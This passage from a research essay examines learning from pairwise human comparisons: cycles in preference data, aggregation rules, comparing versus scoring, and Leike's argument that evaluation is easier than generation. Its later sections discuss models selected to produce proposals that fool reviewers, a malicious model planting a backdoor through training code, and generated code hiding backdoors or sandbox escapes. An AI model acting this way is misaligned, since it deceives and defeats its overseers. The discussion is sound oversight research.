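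The largest body of human evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million of its votes on 129 models. When each model was given a single score, the predicted odds were wrong for closely related models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive on the log-odds scale as the scores implied, so a predicted 70% should have been about 76%. This is probably because near-copies differ in only a few details, which makes the better one easier to pick out. But correcting for this barely changed the ranking, and no model moved by more than 8 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. More flexible statistical models, including one that allows cycles, predicted new votes almost no better than Bradley–Terry, and did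 worse on pairs of language models they hadn't seen compared.

Xing does find a cyclic component in Arena votes that is larger than sampling noise would produce. The two results are compatible, because enough votes make even a tiny departure from a single order detectable. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern among selected Arena models. GPT-4 beat every rival by a majority, but the votes as a whole violated the stronger transitivity conditions.

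These votes reveal little about individual tasks, because a cycle on one prompt can cancel out a cycle on another. In 2025, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* noted that there was no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences, so most counts of cycles among individual outputs come from judge models. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare outputs from trios of models on the same instructions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's choices formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions for the most transitive trios and 8.5% for the trio closest in ability. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the figure was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that independent coin tosses would give. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models.

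Those judges are old, and newer results are mostly better. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the judge model JEV compared 80 responses in every possible pairing, and fewer than 1% of the trios formed a cycle. It satisfied the weak condition in 98.4% of tested cases but the strong one in only 80.2%, so it was more reliable about which response was better than about how much better. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that, across 20 models, the more capable ones tended to produce fewer cycles. The correlation was −0.67 on a set of Quora questions, though the trend weakened when the analysis left out models that strongly favoured one position.

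A judge with fewer cycles is not necessarily more accurate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that asking judges to reason step by step before ranking a pair made them both more accurate and more prone to cycles. An overseer who always prefers the longer output will never produce a cycle, but will be wrong whenever the longer output is worse.

Majority cycles among the outputs that matter seem fairly uncommon, at least in the cases studied so far. Failures of the strong condition are much more common, and they distort the size of score differences more than the order. This may matter for training because the outputs in a pair often come from one policy, which makes them near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that a single scale for all pairs would then misstate the reward differences, but their evidence from summarisation data is mixed, and they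 leave the question open.

### Pooling people who disagree

Disagreement between people can change which output wins even when the majorities form no cycle. Suppose 55% of raters rank three replies in the order A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C. But B has the highest average win rate, at 72.5% compared with 55% for A and 22.5% for C, and B gets the highest fitted score.

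| Pair | Raters preferring the first | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that whenever pairs are equally likely to come up and data are unlimited, the fitted scores rank outputs by their average win rate against the alternatives. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks below it. The result follows from the balance described above, because a higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate.

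B may be the right choice, since every rater puts it first or second, whereas 45% put A last. The problem is that the developer has adopted the Borda count without deciding to, and the outcome depends on details that look technical. No rater prefers C to B, but A would win if C were removed from the set, or if C were kept but never compared with B.

The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, a known property of the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If everyone in the 55% group claims to rank the replies A, C, B, then B's average win rate falls to 45%, C's rises to 50%, and A comes first. This is probably not a serious problem with paid labellers who have no stake in the result, but it could be if a product learns from its own users.

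Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grant less, which seriously harms the students who need it. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from the information and 20% gain 20 units, mentioning it adds an average of 3.2 units per user, yet it loses 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

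The percentages in the table don't show that the raters disagree. Suppose all of them would rank the replies A, B, C if they had time to study them, but A's advantage is subtle and C's flaw is obvious. They might then choose A over each rival only 55% of the time and B over C every time. Bradley–Terry fits the same scores and again puts B first, this time wrongly. Xing proves a version of this result: when some differences are harder to notice than others, the fitted ranking can be wrong even if every majority is correct. You can't tell from pooled percentages alone whether raters have conflicting values or are judging a difference that is hard to see.

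### Outputs that are better in different respects

Sometimes a single careful overseer can't rank two outputs. Suppose a user asks how to tell a friend that the friend's novel isn't ready to publish. One reply is candid and specific, while the other is gentler and more likely to keep the friendship intact. The overseer may think neither is better without thinking they are equally good.

When an overseer can't say which of two replies is better, a standard test in philosophy is to improve one of them slightly. If the replies were exactly equal, adding one useful sentence to either would make it the better one. If the overseer still can't say which is better, the replies weren't equal. Numerical scores can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or unequal, and if they are equal, the slightest increase in one breaks the tie.

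Asking more people doesn't help, because there is no correct order for them to find. When forced to choose, they may go by whichever quality is easiest to notice. If most of them notice the warmth of the gentle reply, the reward model learns that warmth outweighs candour, a trade-off that they may all reject. Leaving incomparable pairs out of the training data, as Christiano and colleagues did, doesn't solve this, because the reward model still ranks the outputs in those pairs.

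A narrower criterion removes some of these cases. An overseer may be able to say which reply is more candid and which is kinder, and raters in *Safe RLHF* agreed more often when they judged one quality at a time. But the developer then has to decide how to weigh the qualities against each other. If the criterion doesn't settle that, the developer can record that both outputs are acceptable and not train the model to prefer either.

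### Learning preferences without scores

One reply to the problem of cycles is to give up on scores. Munos and colleagues (2023) proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which Liu and colleagues describe as having two parts. A network learns the probability that people prefer one response to another, and two language models then play a game in which each tries to produce responses that beat the other's. The aim is a policy $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent $\pi'$:

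$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{P}(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The solution is the von Neumann winner, a policy that no other policy beats on average. Swamy and colleagues (2024) developed one of several later methods in the same family.

For the 70% cycle, the solution is to write each reply a third of the time. A policy that always wrote A would lose to C 70% of the time, but the even mix ties with every opponent. Mixing seems sensible when the three replies reflect different tastes, but less so when the question is factual, only one reply is correct, and the cycle comes from overseers' mistakes. The policy would then be wrong two-thirds of the time, and the preference data would not show it.

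The method doesn't resolve disagreement either. In the pooled example, 55% prefer A to each rival, so the game's solution is always to write A. Using a game instead of scores thus replaces the Borda count with majority rule, and the 45% who rank A last always get the output they like least.

Greater flexibility also makes preferences harder to estimate. A reward model uses every comparison that involves an output to estimate its score, whereas a fully general preference model has to learn each pair separately. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyzes a simple case in which outputs do have true scores. With the same number of labels, the general model's worst-case error bound is larger by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of outputs, and a policy trained against the model can exploit its errors.

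A compromise is to keep the score and add a smaller term for cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give each output a score $r$ and a short list of numbers $v$, and predict the log-odds of preferring output $i$ to output $j$ from

$$r_i - r_j + v_i^{\top} W v_j,$$

where the matrix $W$ satisfies $W^{\top} = -W$, so swapping the outputs reverses the sign. The first part ranks outputs and the second can represent a cycle. The model needs to read each output only once, which avoids the cost of running a judge on every pair. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the gain for one small model was 1.23%. This is modest, as one would expect if cycles are rare.

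### Separating groups and choosing a rule

When people disagree about outputs, developers can try to model the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model that returns a range of possible scores for each output, which is wide when people judge the output by different standards. They tested it on Bai and colleagues' combined helpfulness and harmlessness data without telling the model which criterion the labeller had used. The outputs explained 0.53 of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, so the method revealed that relevant information was missing.

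It was also useful for safety. Ordinary reward models trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into misbehaving. One version of the new model preferred it for 32.1% when ranking responses by average score, but for 13.4% when ranking them by a pessimistic estimate of each score. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%.

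Finding the groups themselves is harder. If half the raters rank three outputs A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, and the same happens if half rank them B, C, A and half A, C, B. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Qin and colleagues have proved that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify hidden types of annotators, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Recording which comparisons came from the same person would also help.

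Even if the groups are known, somebody has to decide what the model does when they conflict. Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, to choose a voting rule openly. In the pooled example, majority rule selects A and the Borda count selects B from the same rankings. Developers would also have to specify who counts as a rater and which outputs are candidates. No rule will satisfy everyone, but people can at least object to a rule they know about. In some cases developers can avoid the conflict by letting users choose, or by giving different answers to people in different situations.

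### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) make the more basic objection that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. People's preferences may be uninformed, formed on the spot, or about things that aren't theirs to decide, so a model that satisfied them perfectly could still behave badly.

There is some evidence that annotations don't measure stable preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one from cues in the question, especially on matters of value. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Developers who choose a voting rule without first checking whether the answers reflect preferences may be combining answers that don't.

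However, the argument for training on comparisons doesn't require the criterion to be a preference. An overseer can compare two programs for correctness, or two replies for compliance with a written policy, while personally liking the worse one. The choice is then evidence about whether the output meets the standard, and it can be wrong. The objection is much stronger for a criterion such as "helpful" if researchers let labellers decide what the word means, as Bai and colleagues mostly did, because the criterion then differs little from the labellers' preferences.

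An external standard is independent of what overseers like, so using one requires premise 2, that their choices track the standard. A labeller asked to judge compliance with a policy may still pick the more pleasant reply.

### What changes as tasks get harder

For a criterion like correctness, difficulty doesn't affect whether the outputs have an order. A valid proof is better than an invalid one even if nobody can tell them apart, so a cycle in the recorded comparisons of proofs must come from the overseers. These cycles may well become more common on hard tasks. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) cites earlier findings that cycles are more frequent with smaller models and with complex or subjective tasks.

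Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models which of two US cities has more people, an easy task, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, a hard one. Both questions have a true order. On both tasks, the models violated strong transitivity by more than noise could explain, even with the wording and the order of the options held fixed. The researchers then estimated how many rankings each model seemed to be switching between. Three models used more rankings on the harder task, two used fewer, and two used a single ranking on both.

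People disagree about values even on easy tasks, such as judging which of two jokes is funnier. Harder tasks add disagreement about facts, including among experts, and pooled comparisons mix the two kinds of disagreement. A developer might then respond to a factual error by balancing two groups' interests, when the raters needed more time or better evidence.

On larger tasks, which are often harder, two outputs are probably more likely to be better in different respects. If two outputs are equally likely to be ahead on each of $k$ independent qualities, the chance that one of them is ahead on all of them is $2^{1-k}$, which is 50% for two qualities and about 6% for five. Real qualities tend to be correlated, so the true chance falls more slowly, but a research report has many more qualities than a two-line summary. Helping the overseer see each quality more clearly won't remove this problem,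 because someone still has to decide how to weigh them.

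## Whether comparing is easier than scoring or producing

Premise 2 requires the overseer's choices to track the criterion. Developers usually give two reasons to expect this: people compare two outputs more reliably than they score one, and people can judge work they couldn't have produced. Both reasons are about relative ease. Even if comparing is easier than scoring, and much easier than producing, the overseer could still pick the worse output on most of the pairs that matter.

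### Two noisy scores or one noisy comparison

Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, give a condition under which comparing is the better method. Suppose a scorer sees one output and reports its true quality plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_s$. Ranking two outputs by separate scores means subtracting one score from the other, which combines the two errors into one of size $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_s$. An overseer who sees both outputs makes a single judgment, with an error of size $\sigma_c$. If the margin is $\Delta$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chances of getting the order right are

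$$P_{\text{score}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_s}\right), \qquad P_{\text{compare}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_c}\right),$$

so comparing is more accurate whenever $\sigma_c < \sqrt{2}\,\sigma_s$. If the margin equals $\sigma_s$, separate scores give the right order 76% of the time. Comparing gives it 84% of the time if $\sigma_c$ equals $\sigma_s$, but only 69% if $\sigma_c$ is twice as large.

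The factor $\sqrt{2}$ is the 1.4142 in Thurstone's law. The simplest version of that law assumes that a judge forms a separate impression of each item and picks the higher one, so comparing is exactly as noisy as scoring twice. Any advantage must come from something the overseer does only when looking at both outputs together, such as going straight to the line where two programs differ. Shared errors cancel in a comparison, as Kim and colleagues point out, but an overseer who is equally generous to both outputs will also rank them correctly by scoring them one at a time. The cancellation favours comparing when the overseer's standard drifts between scores, or when different people score the two outputs.

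Zhao and colleagues report that comparing reduced noise by a factor of 4.5 for one 14-billion-parameter judge model. Their training results are much less clear. They trained a small Qwen model for 500 steps and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed rival. Training on separate scores produced a win rate of 49.0%, while training on comparisons with a single opponent produced 48.2%, 51.2% or 46.5%, depending on the opponent. After correction for answer length, training on separate scores did better than all three. Their full method, which changes opponents as the model improves, did slightly better than separate scores with and without this correction. However, the scores came from a reward model that was itself fitted to comparisons, and a different model made the side-by-side judgments, so the results don't isolate the effect of asking the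 same judge to compare instead of score.

### Judging the approach of a piece of advice

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, asked the same judges in two ways. The researchers wanted a model that would comfort some people who bring it a personal problem and challenge others, as human advisers do. For each of 300 situations posted on Reddit, they had six candidate replies and one human reply, and needed to know which candidates came closest to the human's approach.

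Two judge models, Gemma and Qwen, rated replies individually and by comparison. When scoring individually, they rated each reply on how soothing it was and on how well it supported the person's own judgment and a realistic view of the situation. When comparing, they saw a candidate reply beside the human reply, in both orders, and rated the difference on the same two qualities.

| Measure | Scoring separately | Comparing with the human reply |
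|---|---|---|
| The two judges agree on which of two candidates is closer | 74.6% | 87.7% |
| Correlation between the judges' preferences within a situation | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Judge calls per candidate needed for a correlation of 0.8 | about 7 | 1.6 |
| Agreement with the majority of human rankings | 63–69% | 73% |

The gap was wider for the pairs selected for training. The researchers kept only pairs in which one candidate was clearly closer to the human reply, then checked whether the other judge agreed on which one was closer. It agreed on 87% or 90% of the pairs built by comparing, depending on which judge did the checking, but on only 53% or 47% of the pairs built from separate scores, which is no better than chance. Noisy scores would explain this, because keeping only the largest differences tends to keep the largest errors.

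The advantage didn't extend to the quality of the advice. The two judges' separate scores for quality correlated at 0.59 for replies from one model and 0.78 across models, making them more reliable than their separate scores for approach, which correlated at 0.36. This doesn't show that scoring quality works better than comparing it, but single training runs tested the two methods of choosing training replies more directly. The two judges' ratings for truthfulness and accountability rose by 0.31 and 0.24 points on a seven-point scale when the researchers chose replies by comparing quality, and by 0.32 and 0.26 when they chose by scoring it. Comparing did help with approach. The trained model challenged people in 44% and 37% of the situations that called for it, against 39% and 31% when the researchers used separate scores.

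A likely reason is that there is no natural zero for how challenging a reply is, so a judge needs something to compare it with. But judges may already have a workable idea of what a good reply looks like.

Most of these figures measure agreement between two models, which can share mistakes. Both judges rated the best of the trained models as less harmful than the starting model, by an average of 0.36 points, but human raters rated it as more harmful, by 0.21 points.

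### Side-by-side judging and surface features

The noise model assumes that errors don't favour either output. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested what happens when one output has an appealing but irrelevant feature. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, found which one a judge model preferred, and had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more wordy and complex, or more flattering. They told the rewriting model to leave the facts unchanged, even wrong ones. The judges then changed their preference in about 35% of cases when comparing answers and about 9% when scoring each answer separately. The results were similar for all three kinds of rewriting and all four judges, which were open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

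A change of preference on MT-Bench isn't necessarily a mistake, since a more confident answer may really be clearer. The researchers therefore ran a second test with 400 prompts whose formatting requirements a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They told the judges to consider only those requirements. When both answers met all of them, judges who scored the answers separately gave them identical scores for 85% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the judge. When the judges compared the answers directly, they could declare a tie but did so for only 2% to 7% of these pairs.

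A scorer that gave every answer full marks would also produce many ties and few reversals, so stability alone is weak evidence of accuracy. The next test therefore paired an answer that met every requirement with one that broke one, two or three of them. With plain wording, the two larger judges mostly identified the better answer under either method. When the worse answer was made more assertive, accuracy stayed about the same for separate scores but fell sharply for comparisons, especially when that answer broke only one or two requirements.

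Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, had already reported that comparing strengthens judge models' preferences for long answers and an authoritative tone. These results are compatible with those of Kumar and colleagues if putting outputs side by side makes every difference more noticeable, including the irrelevant ones. A small change to the formula shows the effect. Let $b$ be the pull of a surface feature towards the worse output:

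$$P_{\text{correct}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - b}{\sigma}\right).$$

Suppose one output is better than another by 0.5, and an overseer's error is 1 when comparing them directly and 1.41 when subtracting two scores. If the outputs don't differ on the surface, the overseer picks the better one 69% of the time by comparing and 64% by scoring. Now suppose the worse output is more assertive, which shifts the judgment in its favor by 1 when the overseer compares and by 0.2 when the overseer scores. The overseer then picks the better output 31% of the time by comparing and 58% by scoring. Reducing the error in the comparison to 0.5 would lower the 31% to 16%.

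The date programs fit this pattern. A rater who scored them separately after a few tests on recent dates would probably give both full marks, but one who compared them side by side would prefer A because it is tidier. Neither method reveals the fault in A, but a tie does less damage in training than a confident preference for the wrong program.

All the judges in these experiments are models, and most are small or old by current standards. Human overseers may respond less strongly to the same features, or they may respond to different ones.

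### Leike's argument that judging is easier than producing

Scoring and comparing both involve judging someone else's work. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, based much of his case for optimism on the claim that judging work is easier than doing it. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) sets out the argument in roughly four steps.

1. In many fields, evaluating a piece of work is easier than producing it.
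2. Alignment research is like those fields.
3. People can therefore train a model to do alignment research that they couldn't have done themselves.
4. The model doesn't have to be fully aligned, because people can discard any research they can't rigorously evaluate.

His evidence for the first step comes from computer science, games, consumer products, jobs and academic research. In computer science he points to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in a number of steps that grows only moderately with the problem's size. A completed Sudoku grid takes seconds to check, however long it took to fill in. Most computer scientists believe that there is no comparably fast way to solve some problems in NP.

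Critics object that this evidence is selected. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easy in general. Leike's remark that any sport worth watching lets spectators see who is ahead has the same problem, because people don't pay to watch sports they can't follow. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a single word and stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

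Defenders of the principle reply that an overseer doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. If one is too obscure to assess, the overseer can ask for a simpler one. This reply works when overseers know they are unsure, but it doesn't help with date program A, because the overseer who tested it on recent dates has no doubts about it.

Confirming a fault is also much easier than showing that there are none. Once someone suggests the interval from 1890 to 1915, a reader can check it and see the fault in A within seconds, but no single interval shows that B is free of faults. Similarly, cryptographers can usually confirm a claimed attack on a cipher, but nobody has proved that a widely trusted cipher such as AES is secure. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike relies on this asymmetry when he says that confirming a bug is much easier than finding it. The asymmetry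 is the main reason for giving overseers a model that looks for flaws.

For some problems, comparing two answers is even easier than checking one. Suppose two models each propose a short route through 50 cities. Showing that a route is the shortest possible may be very hard, but anyone can add up the distances and see which of the two is shorter. This works because the overseer can measure the difference between the routes. There is usually no similar measure for comparing two programs or two research proposals.

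### Products, jobs and conference papers

Leike's everyday examples depend on people seeing results. Buyers can tell which of two smartphones they prefer without being able to build one, because they can hold the phones and see how long the batteries last. He makes an exception for nutritional supplements, because checking their contents takes laboratory equipment and buyers can only take the pills and see how they feel. He notes that such markets are often flooded with poor products. He also argues that companies spend far less effort assessing employees than the employees spend working, but still get some information from it, since promotions and dismissals would otherwise be close to random. But a manager usually sees how an employee's work turns out over months or years, while an overseer comparing two outputs for training often has to choose before anyone has used either.

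Academic research is the most relevant example because its quality has no objective score. Leike cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. By his estimate, writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 hours (four reviews of three hours each). Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. For papers rated highly enough for a talk or special mention, they agreed to accept 94% of the time. He considers this high, given that labellers working on OpenAI's much simpler tasks agreed with each other about 70% to 80% of the time.

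The 77% is less impressive when compared with chance. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time, since both would reject most papers, so 77% is about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement would also mean that each committee had rejected 46% of the papers that the other accepted. The reviews clearly carry information, and the 94% suggests that they carry more when the margin is wide, but they are much less dependable for papers near the borderline.

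Two committees can also agree because both like the same fashionable method or miss the same error. Leike partly accepts this point. He claims only that the principle seems to hold for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, not that such papers advance knowledge, and getting in mostly means that reviewers liked the paper. The 12-hour figure also depends on trust, because reviewers seldom rerun the experiments and mostly assume that the authors reported them honestly.

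For the second step of the argument, Leike says evidence from other fields suggests, but doesn't show, that alignment research is easy to evaluate. He adds that if it weren't, human researchers would be in trouble too, because someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anybody else. This seems right about proposals that nobody can assess, but it overlooks the risk that people may be too easily convinced by an argument with a hidden flaw. Between human colleagues, this risk is limited because most flaws are honest mistakes.

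### How far the advantage reaches

In a later post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike estimated that the gap between labellers' ability to demonstrate a task and their ability to evaluate it in OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments was about two to three orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. By that estimate, if a model's answers were about as good as the labellers' own, the labellers could still usefully judge models trained with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute.

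The figure is weak evidence because it appears in a footnote, with no data or method. It concerns general-purpose labellers and the kinds of request that customers sent to OpenAI's early models, many of which were probably easy to judge by reading the answer. Leike is more cautious when he plans for harder work. His target is models up to four orders of magnitude beyond human level, an estimate he calls a rough educated guess. He counts on easier evaluation to cover at least one or two of those orders of magnitude, and on weak-to-strong generalisation to cover another. Methods that help the overseer would have to cover any that remain.

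Even if the estimate is right, the advantage is temporary. If the computation used to train leading models grew tenfold every two years, an advantage of two to three orders of magnitude would last four to six years. After that, labellers would be judging work outside the range the estimate covers. Computation is also a poor measure of how hard an answer is to check, and Leike acknowledges that it is an imperfect proxy for capability. A model can be far better than people at trivia and worse at arithmetic, so the advantage probably varies widely between tasks.

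### Producers who know more than the judge

Leike gives counterexamples to his own principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Writing your own signature is easier than deciding whether a given squiggle is yours. It is also easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard to tell whether apparently random data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

In the encryption case, the producer knows the key and the judge doesn't. If the producer hands over the key, the judge can decrypt the file and see the dog. During Leike's talk, an audience member pointed out that digital signatures, by contrast, are very hard to forge without the secret key but that everyone can verify them, and Leike agreed. Cryptographers can thus design a system to make checking hard or easy. A developer can try to make checking easy by requiring outputs to come with evidence a person can follow.

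Leike would have the overseer reject work that depends on a claim the model can't justify, even if the model is reliable about such claims. For example, a model might write a program that works only if a certain large number is prime. If the model gives no grounds for believing that it is, the overseer would throw the program away, even if the number is in fact prime. Leike accepts that developers would lose some good work this way and that the loss might be substantial.

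A pairwise comparison doesn't allow this remedy, because the overseer has to name a winner. One program gets rewarded even if both rely on an unsupported hunch. The fourth step of Leike's argument therefore requires the overseer to judge each output on its own, or at least to have the option of rejecting both.

A more practical case is code that must be reviewed before anyone runs it. Developers may worry that a program written by a model contains a hidden backdoor or a way to escape its restricted environment. Leike leaves open how much easier evaluation is under these conditions, and says that rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He mentions Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioural property. People who write their own program can also keep to methods they understand,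 while a reviewer has to deal with whatever methods the author chose.

### Work selected to look good

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected to the principle more directly in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, an earlier post in which Leike proposed automating alignment research. Wentworth argued that training a model to write proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer.

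Critics sometimes support this objection with a counting argument. Suppose a trillion possible ten-page proposals would persuade a reviewer, and a thousand of them are correct. A system that picked at random from the persuasive ones would find a correct one once in a billion tries. Selecting more strongly for persuasiveness wouldn't help, because the incorrect proposals would all persuade the reviewer too.

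However, the counting argument would also imply that human researchers' persuasive proposals are correct only about one time in a billion. They are correct far more often, because most researchers are trying to be right, not choosing at random from everything that would persuade a reviewer. The numbers also depend on the review, since a flawed proposal that survives an hour's reading may not survive a month of scrutiny by informed critics. Defenders of Leike's principle think that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but soon becomes harder than good work as the review gets longer.

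The remaining objection is still serious. When a human researcher submits a proposal, the reviewer can usually assume that it wasn't written just to get past review. But a model trained on reviewers' choices has been selected for producing proposals that get past review, whether or not it intends to deceive. The question is then whether catching a bad proposal is easier than producing a bad one that will pass. Comparing evaluation with honest generation doesn't answer this. Premise 5 covers how strongly training favours outputs that pass without being good.

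Leike concedes that outputs built to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, though perhaps still easier to evaluate than to generate. His example is a malicious model that writes training code and secretly controls the source of random numbers, which is enough to plant a backdoor in the model being trained. A reviewer who doesn't know that such an attack exists will miss it because nothing in the code would look wrong, and a second reviewer with the same knowledge would miss it too.

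### Proofs that a machine can check

Leike also describes a kind of work in which persuasion is useless. A model receives a formal mathematical statement and returns a proof or a counterexample. The model writes the proof in a formal language in which each step must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A short, well-tested program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step is valid. He argues that people could safely use such a system without trusting the model.

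The checker applies the criterion to one output at a time, so no comparison is needed here. It rejects a proof with a subtle gap just as surely as one with an obvious error, and an assertive tone has no effect on the result. If two proofs are both invalid, it rejects both. An overseer has to compare two accepted proofs only if somebody also cares which is shorter or easier to understand.

The checker establishes that the proof is valid for the statement as formalised, but a person still has to decide whether that statement means what was intended. If a formal version of a theorem about primes accidentally counts 1 as a prime, it is a different theorem, and proving it does not establish the original. Similarly, a software specification that wrongly makes every fourth year a leap year would allow a model to prove that date program A is correct. Writing an accurate specification can take as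 much work as writing the program, and reviewers have to judge it by reading.

Partial formalisation leaves more for experts to read. If a mathematical paper has a checked proof of its main lemma but an ordinary written argument from the lemma to the theorem, the checker covers only the lemma. Experts still have to assess the written argument, and the theorem is only as reliable as that argument. A formal proof also doesn't show that a theorem was worth proving.

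### How the answer varies with the task

Comparing has an advantage when quality has no obvious scale, as with the tone of a reply or the approach taken in a piece of advice, and a fixed reference output helps in these cases. Separate scores seem safer for requirements that an output either meets or doesn't, since two outputs can both pass or both fail. Developers can also combine the two methods. Jeong and colleagues had a judge model reason about each answer separately before comparing the pair. This reduced the bias on a test designed to mislead judges, and it did better than separate scoring on the ordinary questions of MT-Bench.

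Whether overseers can judge work that they couldn't produce depends mainly on what they can observe. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to code, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. This is true if "works" means that the pages load and the buttons respond. But a visitor can't tell whether someone could steal the users' messages, and a specialist may need weeks to find out.

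Research tasks also differ in how easily people can evaluate them. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is most optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate through experiments, formal methods or both, and suggests using that work to help automate the rest. The rest is conceptual work, such as an argument that a training method will stay safe when models become much more capable. No experiment available today would settle such an argument, and reviewers can't formalise its key terms without first agreeing on what they mean. Reviewers can say which of two such arguments is more convincing, but they have little evidence about how often the more convincing one is right.

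Leike doesn't expect unaided human judgment to keep up on every kind of task. In his talk, he plotted AI progress against task difficulty and pointed out that the difficulty people can reliably evaluate doesn't rise as models improve. He expects training on human comparisons to start failing near the point where models pass that level.

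## How task difficulty turns into wrong comparisons

A pair of outputs is difficult for an overseer to the extent that they are likely to choose the worse one, given the knowledge, time and tools available to them. A task is difficult for the overseer if it tends to produce such pairs. Difficulty therefore depends on the overseer as well as the outputs. For example, the pair of date programs becomes easy if someone gives the overseer a list of century years to test.

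### Difficulty for the overseer and for the model

A task is difficult for a model if the model seldom does it well. Judging an output can be much easier or much harder than producing it, so a task that is difficult for the model isn't necessarily difficult for the overseer to judge, and vice versa.

A task can also be vague without being hard for the overseer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "fuzzy" if it lacks clear evaluation criteria, and hard to supervise if human judgment of the results is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, since nobody can write down the rule, but people do it reliably.

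*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated the difficulty of solving a problem from the difficulty of detecting errors in a solution. Fifteen language models solved problems with known answers and then judged one another's solutions, one at a time. On problems that fewer models could solve, the judges rejected more of the correct solutions but did not consistently catch more or fewer of the incorrect ones. How many incorrect solutions they caught depended more on which model had written them, because stronger models made errors that were harder to detect.

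These results also apply to pairs. Suppose a judge accepts a correct solution with probability $t$, rejects an incorrect one with probability $n$, and picks at random if both get the same verdict. If the two verdicts are independent, the judge picks the correct solution with probability $(t+n)/2$. With $t = 0.9$ and $n = 0.7$, this probability is 80%. If a stronger model writes the incorrect solution and $n$ drops to 0.4, it falls to 65%. So comparisons can get harder for the same judge on the same task just because the models producing the outputs improve.

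In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged the steps of their own solutions to open-ended mathematics problems. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. But a judge that approved every step would score the same as the share written correctly, so the result shows only that the models flagged more incorrect steps than correct ones.

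### A model with noise and bias

The formula for ranking two outputs by separate scores, with a bias added, can also describe how difficulty affects an overseer's choice. Suppose the overseer perceives the quality of each output with independent normal noise of standard deviation $s$, and picks the output that seems better. With a margin of $m$ and a bias of $b$ towards the worse output, the choice is correct with probability

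$$q = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m-b}{s\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

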